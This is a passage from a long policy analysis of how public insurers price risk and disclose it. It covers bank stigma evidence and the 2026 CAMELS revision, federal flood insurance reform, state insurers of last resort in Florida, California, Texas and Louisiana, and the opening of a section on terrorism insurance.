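The named banks also lent less. Anbil and Vossmeyer found that, in the Federal Reserve's southeastern district, loan portfolios at named banks fell by 15.3 percentage points relative to those at banks that had borrowed from the Federal Reserve, which kept its borrowers' names secret. Banks that continued to use the RFC saw a relative fall of 5.5 points, so part of the larger drop probably reflects how weak the RFC's borrowers were. However, Vossmeyer notes that a 2001 study by Joseph Mason found positive effects from publication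 among Federal Reserve member banks.

A second episode shows how much depends on deposit insurance. After the national bank holiday of March 1933, New York's state regulator stopped publishing the balance sheets of state-chartered banks for two years, while the federal regulator continued to publish those of national banks. Anderson and Copeland compared the two groups outside the big cities. Deposits were falling everywhere, but by the end of 1933 state banks had about 4% more than they would have had if their deposits had fallen at the same rate as the national banks'. In neighboring New Jersey, where disclosure did not differ between the two kinds of bank, they did equally well.

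The state banks' advantage disappeared in 1934, when federal insurance began. Insured depositors no longer needed to study their bank's financial statements, so hiding them made no difference to these depositors. This supports the regulators' explanation of why bad news causes withdrawals, but it also suggests that secrecy today mainly protects banks from withdrawals by uninsured depositors.

A public sign of weakness can hurt a bank long after a crisis ends. The government reopened banks in stages after the 1933 holiday, and the public took a late reopening as a sign of weakness. *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2023) found that deposits grew more slowly at banks that reopened even a few days or weeks late, including some at least as strong as those that reopened earlier. The stigma lasted a decade. However, money mostly moved between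 banks and communities, and the study found no measurable effect on how quickly local economies recovered.

### What banks paid to avoid suspicion

More recent evidence comes from the discount window, through which the Federal Reserve lends to banks against collateral. The Federal Reserve did not name borrowers at the time, but banks worried that their borrowing would become known, as it sometimes had. In December 2007 the Federal Reserve introduced the Term Auction Facility, in which banks bid against each other for loans, and designed it to carry less stigma than the discount window.

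In *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (2011), Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues used the auctions to measure that fear. The same banks could use either facility with the same collateral, and where the terms differed, the discount window generally offered better ones. Every winning bidder paid the lowest accepted bid. A bank that lost an auction could still borrow from the discount window, so it had no financial reason to bid above the window's rate.

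Between December 2007 and September 2008, more than half of the participating banks bid above the discount window's rate. About half of those did so in at least two-thirds of the auctions they entered, so occasional mistakes are an unlikely explanation. Across the auctions and two other sources of funding, banks were willing to pay an average of about 44 basis points extra to avoid the window. That average rose to 126 basis points after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008.

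Overbidding was more common among banks outside New York. The Federal Reserve published weekly totals for each of its districts, and in a district with few large banks, a jump in the total could reveal which bank had borrowed. Secrecy therefore protects a bank better when it could be confused with many others.

The study measures what banks feared, not what depositors would have done. *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar, 2024) found clear evidence that the fear persisted in later years. Hal Scott of the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group, disputes research of this kind in the *Hal Scott Statement on Stigma and the Discount Window*. He notes that overnight lending between banks, which one New York Fed study used for comparison, has shrunk from more than $100 billion a day before the crisis to between $2 billion and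 $4 billion.

### Rankings that regulators do publish

Regulators have sometimes published bad news about named banks without causing a run. In May 2009 the Federal Reserve announced how 19 large banks would fare in a deeper recession. Ten needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. But the Treasury had promised to supply whatever they could not raise from investors, so a depositor who learned of a shortfall also knew how the bank would fill it. The bank in the earlier example had no such promise.

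Europe's experience fits Isaac's warning about inflated grades. In 2010, European supervisors published test results for 91 banks, and only seven failed. Ireland's two largest banks passed, yet within months the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. It is hard to tell how much of the leniency came from pressure to avoid bad news and how much from poor forecasting.

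The Federal Reserve still publishes its stress test results, and since 2020 it has used them to set a different capital requirement for each large bank. Holding more capital is costly, so the requirement works somewhat like a risk-based premium that everyone can see.

Another public ranking is the yearly list of globally systemic banks that the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, has published since 2011. The list places banks in tiers, and those in higher tiers must hold more extra capital, from 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets. The scores are based on size, complexity, cross-border business, links to other banks and how hard the bank would be to replace. They measure how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely it is to fail, so the list doesn't prove that regulators can safely publish a risk grade.

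A high place on the list gives depositors no reason to run, and may even reassure them that the government would step in. The insurer can therefore publish the part of a risk-based charge that reflects how large a loss could be, even if it hides the part that reflects how likely a loss is.

### The 2026 revision

Because the ratings are secret, the rules for assigning them are among the few parts of the system that outsiders can argue about. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026) notes that banks generally cannot challenge their ratings in public either, so any change to the rules matters more to them.

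Banks complained that examiners gave the management component too much weight. The regulators' analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025 supported this complaint. It suggested that management had influenced composite ratings more than any other component, especially in recent years. In May 2026, regulators proposed removing the instruction to give management "special consideration" in the composite. Examiners would generally rate management 3 or worse only if its weaknesses created a material financial risk, though unreliable accounts or serious lawbreaking could also justify such a rating. They would no longer consider how well a bank responded to recommendations from auditors and supervisors.

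On December 4, 2026, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC, 2026) announced the final version of the revised CAMELS rating system, the first comprehensive revision in 30 years. It keeps the six components but focuses the ratings on factors that materially affect a bank's finances and risk. The council, which coordinates the agencies' examinations, can only recommend the change, and each agency must adopt it separately. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, plans to issue its own proposal shortly and will use the old system until it adopts a new one (Newsroom America, *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System*, 2026). In August, the OCC and the FDIC had already told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, 2026).

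Clifford Rossi argued in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* (2026) that the proposal to reduce scrutiny of management would cause regulators to miss clear signs of future trouble. Campbell (2026) reported in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* that banks, credit unions and supervisors objected that the proposal left its central term legally ambiguous. The regulators conceded that the change might make the ratings less informative, but thought this unlikely.

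If that happened, premiums would become less accurate too. The FDIC's formula already includes financial ratios, so a rating adds most when it captures something the accounts do not yet show. The clearest example is a badly managed bank with healthy accounts. If its rating improved under the new rules, its premium could fall even though its risk had not changed, and outsiders would not be able to tell.

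### When a hidden price can replace a flat one

The evidence from 1932 and 2007 gives regulators good reason to keep a bank's weakness secret, at least during a crisis. Fear of exposing weak banks explains why premiums are secret but not why a government would make them flat, since the FDIC has varied its premiums since 1993 without publishing each bank's rate.

A secret premium can still encourage a bank to take less risk, because the bank knows what it pays. In the example of the four firms, Firm D would save the same $60 million by halving its risk whether or not anyone else knew its premium. But secrecy removes the pressure from depositors and investors, who cannot react to a premium they do not know.

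For this to work, the insurer needs reliable information of its own, which usually means a right to inspect. It also needs enough customers to hide each one among the others. The FDIC keeps its list of problem banks secret but publishes their combined assets, and American Banker reports that observers try to guess the names from changes in that total. With only four firms, if the insurer announced that it had collected $200 million and the other three firms' accounts showed what they had paid, anyone could work out D's premium by subtraction.

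The main drawback of secrecy is that it weakens accountability. A bank that thinks its rating is unfair cannot dispute it publicly, and its competitors cannot tell whether examiners are favoring it. Legislators can read the premium schedule but cannot check whether examiners placed each bank correctly on it. The same problem arises in the US nuclear industry, which keeps its own ratings of power plants confidential.

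An insurer can reduce this drawback of secrecy without naming any open bank. The FDIC has published failure rates for each group in its 1993 schedule, so outsiders know that premiums rose far less than risk across the groups. The Federal Reserve released Silicon Valley Bank's past ratings after it failed, and regulators could routinely do the same for other failed banks, since those banks no longer have depositors to lose.

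## Federal flood insurance and the repeal of higher premiums

The National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP), run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), sells most of the flood insurance that US households buy. Homeowners get a yearly bill for their premiums, and prospective buyers can ask about them, whereas a bank's deposit insurance premium is secret. In 2012 Congress voted to bring NFIP premiums closer to the flood risk, but in 2014 it undid much of that change. FEMA has since moved toward risk-based premiums again, this time without a new law.

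### Why older buildings paid less

Private insurers left the flood market after Hurricane Betsy hit Louisiana and Mississippi in 1965, and Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) in 1968. Wharton professors Kunreuther and Pauly explain that lawmakers feared high premiums would sharply reduce the value of existing homes, which seemed unfair to the owners. Congress therefore subsidized premiums for people who already lived in high-risk areas.

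The discount depended on a building's age. FEMA maps each community's flood risk and marks high-risk zones, where the chance of a flood is at least 1% a year. A house built before the community's first map qualified for a discount because its builder had no map to consult. Newer houses were supposed to pay the full rate for their zone. *To Improve Is to Change?* (Ortega and Petkov, 2024) reports that about 15% of policies still covered older houses at the special rates in 2020. However, the rates were crude, and some owners of older houses on high ground paid well above their expected loss.

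Under *grandfathering*, an owner whose house was mapped into a high-risk zone after they bought it could keep paying the old zone's rate. This seems fair to someone who followed the rules, but it means the premium doesn't reflect what FEMA has since learned about the risk.

The NFIP roughly broke even until 2005, when storms including Hurricane Katrina produced $17 billion in claims. By early 2014 the program owed the Treasury about $24 billion. Congress canceled $16 billion of the debt in 2017, but new storms added to it, and the Miami Herald has since put the total at $22 billion.

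Low premiums explain much of this. Lehmann (2021) told a Senate committee that, by GAO's estimate, the program collected $11 billion to $17 billion too little in premiums between 2002 and 2013. Houses that flood repeatedly made up about 1% of policies but 25% to 30% of claims, and before 2012 their owners paid at most 35% to 40% of an actuarially fair premium, according to Jaspersen.

### The 2012 law and the bills that followed

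President Obama signed the Biggert-Waters Act in July 2012. It raised many discounted premiums by 20% to 25% a year until they reached the full-risk rate. If an owner sold the house or let the policy lapse, the next policy started at the full rate. The law also required an end to grandfathering.

The Congressional Record's *Homeowner Flood Insurance Affordability Act of 2013* (2014) includes senators' accounts of steep premium increases. Robert Menendez of New Jersey said he had heard from homeowners whose premiums went from $1,000 to $10,000 or $15,000. Mary Landrieu of Louisiana described a woman in Houma who could not sell her home because the buyers learned at closing that flood insurance would cost $8,000 a year instead of $1,400. Both senators chose extreme cases because they were campaigning for relief.

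The Houma case shows why the law frightened people whose own bills had not yet changed. Landrieu estimated that each extra $1,000 a year in premiums cuts what a buyer can afford by $20,000. On that estimate, the $6,600 increase would have cut what the buyers could pay by $132,000. The discount had probably also raised the price many current owners had paid for their homes. If so, ending it meant they lost a discount they had already paid for, while the sellers kept the extra money.

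### Who wanted the increases stopped

In June 2013, less than a year after the signing, the House voted 281 to 146 to bar FEMA from spending money on the increases, according to LCV's *Flood Insurance Reform* (2013). LCV, an environmental group, opposed the delay because cheap insurance encourages building on floodplains.

The coalition for a broader rollback included the national associations of real estate agents and home builders, counties and cities, insurance agents, and the two main bank trade associations. Most of them had an interest in house sales or property values. Florida's governor, Rick Scott, also lobbied in Washington. The National Wildlife Federation, Taxpayers for Common Sense and the R Street Institute, a libertarian research group, opposed the coalition.

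The rollback became the Homeowner Flood Insurance Affordability Act. The House passed it 306 to 91 in March 2014, with nearly all Democrats in favor and Republicans split 126 to 86, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 91*. The Senate then passed it 72 to 22, as the table shows.

| Party | States with an ocean coast | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 14 of 16 | 7 of 25 |
| Democrats and independents | 28 of 29 | 23 of 24 |

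Geography made almost no difference to how Democrats voted, but it divided Republicans sharply. Many Republicans objected to the bill in principle, as a retreat from market pricing, but nearly all of those who voted against it came from states without a coast. This is good evidence that senators were protecting constituents. Having a coast is a rough measure of a state's exposure, though, since rivers flood too. Both senators from landlocked North Dakota sponsored the Senate's version of the bill.

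Strother (2017), in *Congress’ U-turn on flood insurance reform*, counted stories about the program in four newspapers in states where many people had flood insurance. The papers ran few stories while Congress debated the 2012 law, many more after it passed, and fewer again once Congress had undone it. This reversed the pattern political scientists usually expect, in which reforms pass while the public is watching and erode quietly afterward. Strother argues that Congress could make people pay for their risk only as long as few voters noticed.

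Hurricane Sandy weakens this evidence somewhat, because it struck New York and New Jersey in October 2012, between the two laws, and would have generated stories about flood insurance whatever happened to premiums. Strother also stresses that most members of Congress who voted for the rollback had voted for the 2012 law, but the final version of that law was part of a large transportation bill, so many may have voted for it without thinking much about flood premiums.

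### What the rollback cost, and who paid

The 2014 law capped most yearly premium increases at 18% per policy. It restored grandfathering, ended the immediate jump to the full rate after a sale, and refunded some of what people had already paid.

For most homeowners, the law slowed the increases without abandoning the goal of full rates. Lehmann notes that business properties and second homes kept moving toward full rates, with increases of up to 25% a year. Strother therefore goes too far in describing the law as a return to the situation before 2012.

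Slower premium increases reduced revenue, so Congress required every policyholder to pay a yearly surcharge of $25 for a primary residence or $250 for most other properties, regardless of flood risk. A family in a low-risk house that had always paid the full cost of its insurance now paid $25 a year toward other people's discounts. Covering the $6,600 increase in Houma would take 264 of these $25 surcharges. The people who gained from the rollback therefore had far more reason to call their senators than most of those who paid for it.

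### Risk Rating 2.0

FEMA's next change, Risk Rating 2.0, went much further than the 2012 law in measuring risk. It applied to new policies from October 2021 and to renewals from April 2022. FEMA now estimates each building's expected yearly loss with three privately developed catastrophe models and combines this with the cost of rebuilding. The inputs include the distance to water, the type and size of the nearest water bodies, and the building's elevation relative to them (Horn 2019, *National Flood Insurance Program*). Flood zones still determine who has to buy insurance.

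FEMA expected 77% of policyholders to pay more in the first year and the rest to pay less, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Options for Making the National Flood Insurance Program More Affordable*. Ortega and Petkov found that some of the biggest reductions went to owners who had supposedly been receiving a subsidy. Among owners of older houses with discounted rates who renewed, the average price fell by 32%. That average excludes owners who dropped their insurance, some because of steep increases. Even so, it shows that in many cases the old discount had not provided the intended subsidy, and that FEMA had been overcharging some of the people it meant to help.

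New policies pay the full rate at once, but the 18% cap still applies to most existing ones. Gourevitch, Snyder and Kousky (2025), in *Effects of Risk-based Pricing Reform on Flood Insurance Uptake*, used FEMA's figures for single-family homes to compare premiums in September 2022 with full-risk rates. In the median zip code, premiums had to rise by 63% to reach the full rate, which takes three annual increases of 18%. In the areas with the largest changes, they had to rise by 279%, which takes nine increases and lasts until about 2031. Both transitions could take longer if flood losses grow.

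In 2023 Louisiana and nine other states sued FEMA to block the new system, arguing that the agency had acted arbitrarily and had not given the public enough information to check its calculations. The second complaint has some merit. A homeowner can look up a flood zone on a map but cannot easily test the output of a private catastrophe model, so premiums can be harder to dispute even when they are more accurate.

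### How many people dropped their cover

Flood insurance is required only for homes with federally backed mortgages in the high-risk zone, and many owners ignore the rule. In 2019, 48% of households in the zone had flood insurance, while about 2% of those outside it did. The NFIP may therefore lose customers when it raises prices.

Gourevitch and colleagues divided zip codes into four groups by how much their premiums would eventually rise, and used the group with the smallest increases, up to 8%, as the comparison. By October 2024, the number of new policies in the other three groups had fallen by 11%, 24% and 39% relative to the comparison group. The number of existing policies, whose premium increases are capped, fell by 5%, 9% and 13%. The method assumes that all four groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

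Among the zip codes with the largest price increases, new policies fell by 60% in those with the lowest incomes and by 32% in those with the highest. Some households may have switched to private insurers, but probably only a minority, since the NFIP lost 224,000 residential policies between December 2021 and December 2023 while private companies gained 75,000.

Menendez had warned in 2014 that higher premiums would shrink the pool and drive costs up further. That happens when low-risk customers leave, as firms A and B did in the earlier example. But when the people leaving were paying less than they cost to insure, the program's expected losses fall by more than its income. Those households still live in the same houses, though, and some will need public disaster aid after the next flood.

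Ortega and Petkov found that the new system initially reduced the program's revenue by 3.7%, mainly because fewer people bought policies and more dropped them. The cap also reduced revenue, because FEMA lowered overpriced premiums immediately but could raise underpriced ones only in steps. Many remaining policyholders chose higher deductibles, so they also now bear more of the risk.

Price is only one reason people go without flood insurance. After the reform, the number of policies fell by a smaller percentage than premiums rose, and Gourevitch and colleagues suggest that many households don't know their risk or underestimate it. Insurance Business' *Flood insurance is vanishing where the water is rising fastest* (2026) reports that properties at severe risk outnumber federal policies by more than three to one, with the widest gaps in poorer inland communities that FEMA's maps miss.

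### One short extension after another

Congress has to renew the NFIP's authority regularly, and each renewal is a chance to change its premiums. In 2017 the House passed a bill to reduce the cost of repeatedly flooded properties, but it never became law. Several Republicans worried that the bill would raise premiums in their own districts, according to The Habitat Group's *House Passes Flood Reform Act Legislation* (2017).

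*National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that Congress has passed 36 short extensions of the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) since the end of fiscal year 2017. During the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025, the NFIP could not sell or renew policies, and its borrowing limit fell from more than $30 billion to $1 billion. The latest extension runs to December 11, 2026. On December 7, *National Flood Insurance Program Could Lapse (Again) This Week* (Simpson, 2026) reported that Congress had not yet passed another.

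A longer-term reauthorization bill, H.R. 5484, is pending. Leader's Edge's *P&C Government Affairs Update* (2026) reports that members of Congress at a spring 2026 hearing thought a substantive bill was unlikely to pass before the session ended. Republicans at the hearing complained of subsidies for wealthy coastal owners who keep rebuilding, while Democrats emphasized the burden of flooding on poor communities. A presidential task force on FEMA has recommended revising the maps and the rating method again, and encouraging private insurers to take over some of the program's policies.

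### Protecting voters or correcting a mistake?

Defenders of the 2014 rollback had a reasonable case. Congress had ordered FEMA to study whether people could afford the higher premiums, but the increases began before the study was finished. Some of the maps were also wrong. In Lafourche Parish, Louisiana, FEMA's 2008 map left out a 40-mile ring of levees that Congress had authorized in 1965. FEMA acknowledged in 2011 that its policy of leaving out such levees was flawed, but the parish was still appealing in 2014. Coverage later fell in poor areas, which suggests that the worry about affordability was justified too.

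However, these complaints support a different law from the one Congress passed. Congress could have responded to complaints about the maps by delaying increases until FEMA fixed them, as the Senate's first bill would have done. It could have made insurance more affordable for people with low incomes, for example with the vouchers that Kunreuther and Pauly propose. Instead, the final law limited increases for rich and poor homeowners alike. It also gave refunds to owners of vacation homes, a provision that Senator Mike Lee of Utah tried to remove. R Street Institute's *Congress tried to cut subsidies for homes in flood zones* cites the institute's finding that 78.8% of subsidized policies were in counties in the top 30% by home value, though a county's average is weak evidence about any one policyholder.

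Inaccurate flood maps and sudden premium increases help explain why Congress acted, but the desire to protect constituents better explains the kind of relief it chose. Fairness also mattered, particularly the belief that people who had followed the rules should not suddenly lose the value of their homes. That belief is an objection to sudden increases more than to risk-based premiums.

The cap that Congress adopted in 2014 may have helped risk-based pricing survive. Congress undid much of the 2012 law after only 20 months. Risk Rating 2.0 has been in force since 2021, although it will eventually raise some premiums by thousands of dollars a year. FEMA introduced it without a vote in Congress, and most existing customers' bills have risen in steps instead of all at once.

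## State property insurers of last resort and capped rates

Federal flood insurance does not cover wind or fire damage. Homeowners normally buy that coverage from private companies. When those companies fail or leave a dangerous area, owners can turn to a state *insurer of last resort*, which covers people whom private insurers refuse. It collects premiums, but in some states it can also raise money from people who are not its customers.

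Florida created its insurer of last resort, Citizens Property Insurance, in 2002. Rabb (2026) reports in *Florida Citizens’ CEO Cerio to Step Down in January* that ten private insurers recently failed, rates soared, and homeowners moved to Citizens because state law limits its premium increases. Louisiana lost a dozen insurers after the hurricanes of 2020 and 2021, and insurers pulled back from California after a series of wildfires.

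### The 2007 rate freeze

Florida's legislators first designed Citizens to be expensive. Its rates could not undercut those of the 20 leading private insurers, and property owners could not buy from it if any private insurer offered them coverage at an approved rate. After the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 left Citizens in deficit, a 2006 law also required its premiums to eventually cover the cost of reinsurance against a once-in-a-century loss.

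In January 2007, a special session of the legislature undid most of this, and the Florida Office of Insurance Regulation's *Property Insurance Legislation Enacted from 2006 to 2008* lists the changes. The new law canceled an average increase of 23.1% that had taken effect that month for homeowners in the high-risk coastal account, and ordered refunds. It also dropped the reinsurance rule, which prevented another increase averaging 56.5%. The law froze rates for the rest of the year, and legislators later extended the freeze to January 2010. New customers could now choose Citizens if a private offer cost over 25% more, a margin that soon fell to 15%.

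Governor Charlie Crist boasted that he had put the final nail in the coffin of "greedy insurance companies," according to PropertyCasualty360's *2009 a courageous session* (2009). The first extension of the freeze passed the House 106 to 10 and the Senate unanimously. Some inland lawmakers objected to expanding Citizens because most of their constituents were not customers but would have to pay if it ran short. Dennis Ross of Lakeland tried and failed to remove Citizens' power to bill other homeowners (Claims Journal, 2007).

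The January law had already extended the charge from property insurance to most other lines, including car insurance, which raised the premiums subject to it from about $8.2 billion to $35 billion a year. A $1 billion deficit would have cost 12% of a year's premiums under the old base and about 3% under the new one. Far more people would pay, but each would pay less, which may be why so few inland members voted no.

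Concern about affordability explains the freeze better than it explains some of the other changes. The January law also dropped a new restriction on insuring second homes, and in 2008 legislators raised the limit on a house's replacement cost from $1 million to $2 million.

### A cap on yearly increases

A 2009 law replaced the freeze with a 10% cap on each policyholder's annual rate increase, according to Colodny Fass' *Florida’s 2009 Property Insurance Accord*. A later law raised the cap by one percentage point a year, to 12% in 2023 and 15% from 2026. Rates for homes that are not anyone's primary residence can rise by up to 50%.

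Citizens' rates were low even though it had calculated how much higher they needed to be. State law required it to show what it would charge without the cap, and in 2010 its actuaries put the necessary increase at 48% overall, according to Insurance Journal (2010). By early 2022, the necessary increase for homeowners was more than 91%. Closing that gap would take seven yearly increases of 10%, or five of 15%, if costs stayed the same.

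The gap for homeowners has since largely closed. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December 2025 that the board of Citizens had voted to seek an average cut of 2.6% for personal policies. Regulators went further and approved an average cut of 8.8% for standard homeowners policies from July 2026, according to Citizens Property Insurance's *July 2026 Rate, Rule, and Wind-Loss Mitigation Updates* (2026). Years of capped increases had raised premiums, and costs had fallen. A 2022 law had ended, among other things, a rule that made insurers pay the legal fees of policyholders who won in court. Businesses still paid less than the actuarially sound rate, and the board sought an average increase of 10.4% for them.

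Some legislators wanted to remove the cap for new customers while rates were falling. Florida's *HB 275* (2026) would have done so starting that June, except for primary residences in counties with too little competition. Existing customers would have kept the cap, much as existing policyholders did under FEMA's flood reform. The Senate's version died in committee in March 2026.

### Who pays when Citizens runs short

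A very bad hurricane season could use up the money Citizens Property Insurance has for claims. Citizens would then raise more in two steps, which its *Assessments* describes.

1. Citizens adds a one-time surcharge of up to 15% to its own customers' premiums.
2. If that is not enough, it collects an *emergency assessment* of up to 10% a year on nearly every property and casualty policy in Florida, for as many years as it takes. The charge applies to home, renters, car, boat and even pet insurance, whichever company sold the policy.

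Suppose a coastal homeowner pays Citizens $3,000 a year for coverage that should cost $4,500. An inland renter pays private companies $2,000 a year for car and renters insurance. A hurricane then leaves a deficit so large that Citizens imposes the full surcharge, followed by the full assessment for three years.

| | Coastal homeowner | Inland renter |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly premiums | $3,000 | $2,000 |
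| One-time surcharge (15%) | $450 | none |
| Assessment (10% for three years) | $900 | $600 |
| Total extra charges | $1,350 | $600 |

The homeowner's extra charges total less than a single year's $1,500 discount. The renter never had a discount but pays $600 toward repairing other people's houses. The assessment is a percentage of premium, so it has little to do with hurricane risk. An inland family paying $4,000 to insure a teenage driver would owe $400 a year, more than the coastal homeowner owes on the house.

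Floridians have paid such charges before. Citizens had a $1.7 billion deficit from 2005, and its board approved a charge of 2.07% of premium on homeowners across the state, according to Insurance Journal (2006). Homeowners were already paying nearly 7% for the 2004 deficit. The new charge would have been closer to 12% if the state had not put more than $700 million of tax revenue into Citizens.

The maximum charges were higher until 2024 because Citizens kept three separate accounts. A deficit in all three could have led to a 45% surcharge for its own customers and an emergency assessment of up to 30% for nearly everyone else, according to the South Florida Sun Sentinel's *Surcharge risks drop sharply for Citizens Insurance customers next year*. The lower limits spare people a sudden bill, but a large deficit would take longer to pay off.

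Citizens can assess other insurers' customers in Florida to cover its losses, which makes them its unpaid reinsurers. In December 2025 Citizens' chairman, Carlos Beruff, told the board he had "no problem going naked," meaning without private reinsurance. He was describing a bargaining position against reinsurers, and another board member urged caution. Few private insurers could make that threat, because they cannot charge their losses to other companies' customers.

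### From 1.4 million policies to 196,000

Citizens had 1,472,391 policies at the end of 2011 (Weinkle, *A Very Good Number*) and more than 1.4 million again in September 2023. It then shrank to about 385,000 at the end of 2025 and 216,447 at the end of October 2026. *Citizens CEO Tim Cerio to step down as insurer’s policy count falls* (Sczesny, 2026) puts the latest count at 196,000.

More than 20 new private insurers entered Florida after the 2022 reforms, according to Insurance Journal's *Sign of the Times* (2026). Citizens also moves customers to private companies, which offer to take over its policies. About 199,000 policies left this way in October 2025 alone, a Citizens spokesman told News4Jax (*Citizens Insurance no longer Florida's largest property insurer after major policy drop*, 2025). A customer whose private offer is within 20% of the Citizens premium generally loses the right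 to stay. For example, someone paying $3,000 would usually have to leave if offered a private policy at $3,600. Under the 2007 law, existing customers could refuse any private offer, however cheap.

This rule limits the damage from a rate cap because Citizens can charge somewhat less than private companies without keeping the customers those companies want to insure. With fewer houses to insure, Citizens is less likely to need an assessment.

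### California bills the insurers first

California's FAIR Plan also insures homeowners whom private companies turn away. In the areas that burned in the Palisades and Eaton fires of January 2025, the number of homes on the plan had nearly doubled in four years, from 14,272 to 28,440, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers seek to surcharge California homeowners for fire costs*.

The FAIR Plan expected to lose about $4 billion from the Los Angeles fires. In February 2025 the state's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, let it collect $1 billion from the private insurers that back it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAIR Plan to assess insurers $1 billion for L.A. fires* (2025). Insurers paid $260 million in such assessments in the 1990s, after an earthquake and earlier fires, without charging policyholders directly.

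Under a policy Lara introduced in 2024, insurers can ask to recover from their customers half of the first $1 billion of an assessment and everything above that, according to Faegre Drinker's *Navigating California’s $1 Billion FAIR Plan Assessments on Member Insurers* (2025). Policyholders could therefore pay $500 million of a $1 billion assessment and $1.5 billion of a $2 billion one, so California's system resembles Florida's more closely after larger disasters.

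Lara wanted to make the state more attractive to insurers, which have less reason to stay if they must pay for the FAIR Plan's losses. The case for charging insurers is that they turned down the plan's customers. If insurers can pass on the cost, they have less reason to take those customers back.

### Texas keeps its rates still

The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association (TWIA) covers wind and hail damage on the Texas coast. Texas law sets no yearly cap like Florida's, but TWIA raised its rates only twice in a decade, by 5% in 2018 and again in 2022. In October 2024 the state insurance commissioner, Cassie Brown, rejected a 10% increase, saying the hardship it would cause on the coast made it unfair (Insurance Journal, 2025).

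In August 2025, actuaries for the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association (TWIA) calculated that rates should rise by 3% for homes and 5% for businesses. After hearing from elected officials and coastal residents, the board voted 7 to 1, with one abstention, to leave rates unchanged. A year later the board voted unanimously to leave them unchanged again, but by then the actuaries judged the rates higher than necessary, by 9% for homes and 4% for businesses, according to TWIA (2026).

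Between those votes, a 2025 law reduced the amount of money TWIA must have ready for a catastrophe, from enough to cover a loss expected once in 100 years to enough for one expected once in 50. Insurance Journal's *TWIA Board Sets $4.3B as 1-in-50 Probable Maximum Loss* (2026) puts the new requirement at $4.3 billion for the 2026 season. TWIA therefore needs less reinsurance, which may explain part of the improvement. Hurricanes are no less dangerous, and more of the cost of a very severe one would have to be raised afterward.

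### Why Louisiana's rule has lasted

Louisiana requires its insurer of last resort, Louisiana Citizens, to charge at least 10% more than the actuarially justified rate or the highest rate among the larger private insurers in the parish (Louisiana's equivalent of a county), whichever is higher. The rule is meant to ensure that people use Louisiana Citizens only as a last resort.

When the private market collapsed, Louisiana Citizens raised homeowners' rates by 64% in one year, according to The Times-Picayune's *Small signs of progress for Louisiana's insurer of last resort*. Under Florida's present cap, the same increase would take four years.

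The rule has lasted partly because legislators suspend it when it becomes burdensome. They suspended it in uncompetitive markets until 2010, and in 2012 they exempted wind-and-hail policies in 12 parishes until 2015. R Street Institute's *La. Legislature takes wrong turn on rates* (2012) criticized the exemption for coming just as the state was making progress in shrinking Louisiana Citizens. Under Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 113* (2024), the extra 10% again does not apply in parishes with too little competition, from January 2025 until the end of 2027. Under the law, this relief is not meant to be permanent.

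These suspensions do not create a discount, because Louisiana Citizens can still charge the full actuarial rate once the penalty is removed, and state law forbids an inadequate rate. Florida also requires Florida Citizens to set actuarially sound rates that do not compete with private insurers' rates, but the state's cap overrides that requirement. The cap has no end date and applies in every county.

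Louisiana Citizens also has fewer customers to demand lower rates. It had about 114,000 policies in June 2026, nearly 20% below its 2022 peak, according to Biz New Orleans' *Louisiana Homeowners Insurance Market Stabilizes*. At their peaks, Florida's insurer had about ten times as many policies as Louisiana's, in a state with roughly five times as many people. High rates may have kept the number of customers down, in which case the rule reduces the pressure to change it. Even so, a bill to halve the extra charge for two years came within one vote of passing a House committee, failing 9 to 9.

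### Do low rates attract customers and building?

Zawacki (2024), an insurance analyst at S&P Global, attributes the rapid growth of Florida's Citizens to costly lawsuits, scarce reinsurance, private insurers' reluctance to sell more policies, and the limits on rate increases. These all operated at once, so the growth in policies does not show how much the cap contributed.

Louisiana's insurer of last resort also grew rapidly, even though it charged more than private companies. Homeowners whose insurer has failed will pay a high price if nobody else will cover them. A public insurer can therefore grow without a rate cap, though a cap probably makes the growth larger and gives customers less reason to leave. The later decline of Florida's insurer doesn't show how much the cap mattered, because the legal reforms, the new private insurers and the 20% rule all tended to shrink it.

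Cheap insurance should encourage people to build on the coast, but its effect on building is harder to establish because policy counts don't show how many houses would have been built anyway. As a safeguard, Florida planned in 2007 to require new houses within 2,500 feet of the state's coastal construction line to meet a stricter building standard to qualify for Citizens. Legislators repealed the requirement in 2008, before it took effect, because of concerns about the cost of meeting it.

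## Terrorism insurance: free federal cover, repaid after an attack

The federal terrorism insurance program charges nothing until after an attack, unlike Florida's Citizens, which collects premiums from its own customers and bills other people only when it runs short. After an attack, the federal program recovers its payments through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies nationwide, including those of businesses far from any likely target.

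### Why terrorism cover disappeared

Before September 11, 2001, commercial policies normally covered terrorism at no extra cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). The attacks that day cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers bore about two-thirds of it. Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism from the policies they sold, according to the *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) by the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office.

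Lenders would not finance buildings without terrorism insurance, so construction projects stalled, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026). Congress responded in November 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. The program was supposed to last three years, while insurers gathered data and raised enough capital to take on the risk themselves. Congress has extended it four times, most recently to the end of 2027.

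### How the program splits a loss

The government reimburses insurers, not the businesses that suffer the damage. The process has six parts.

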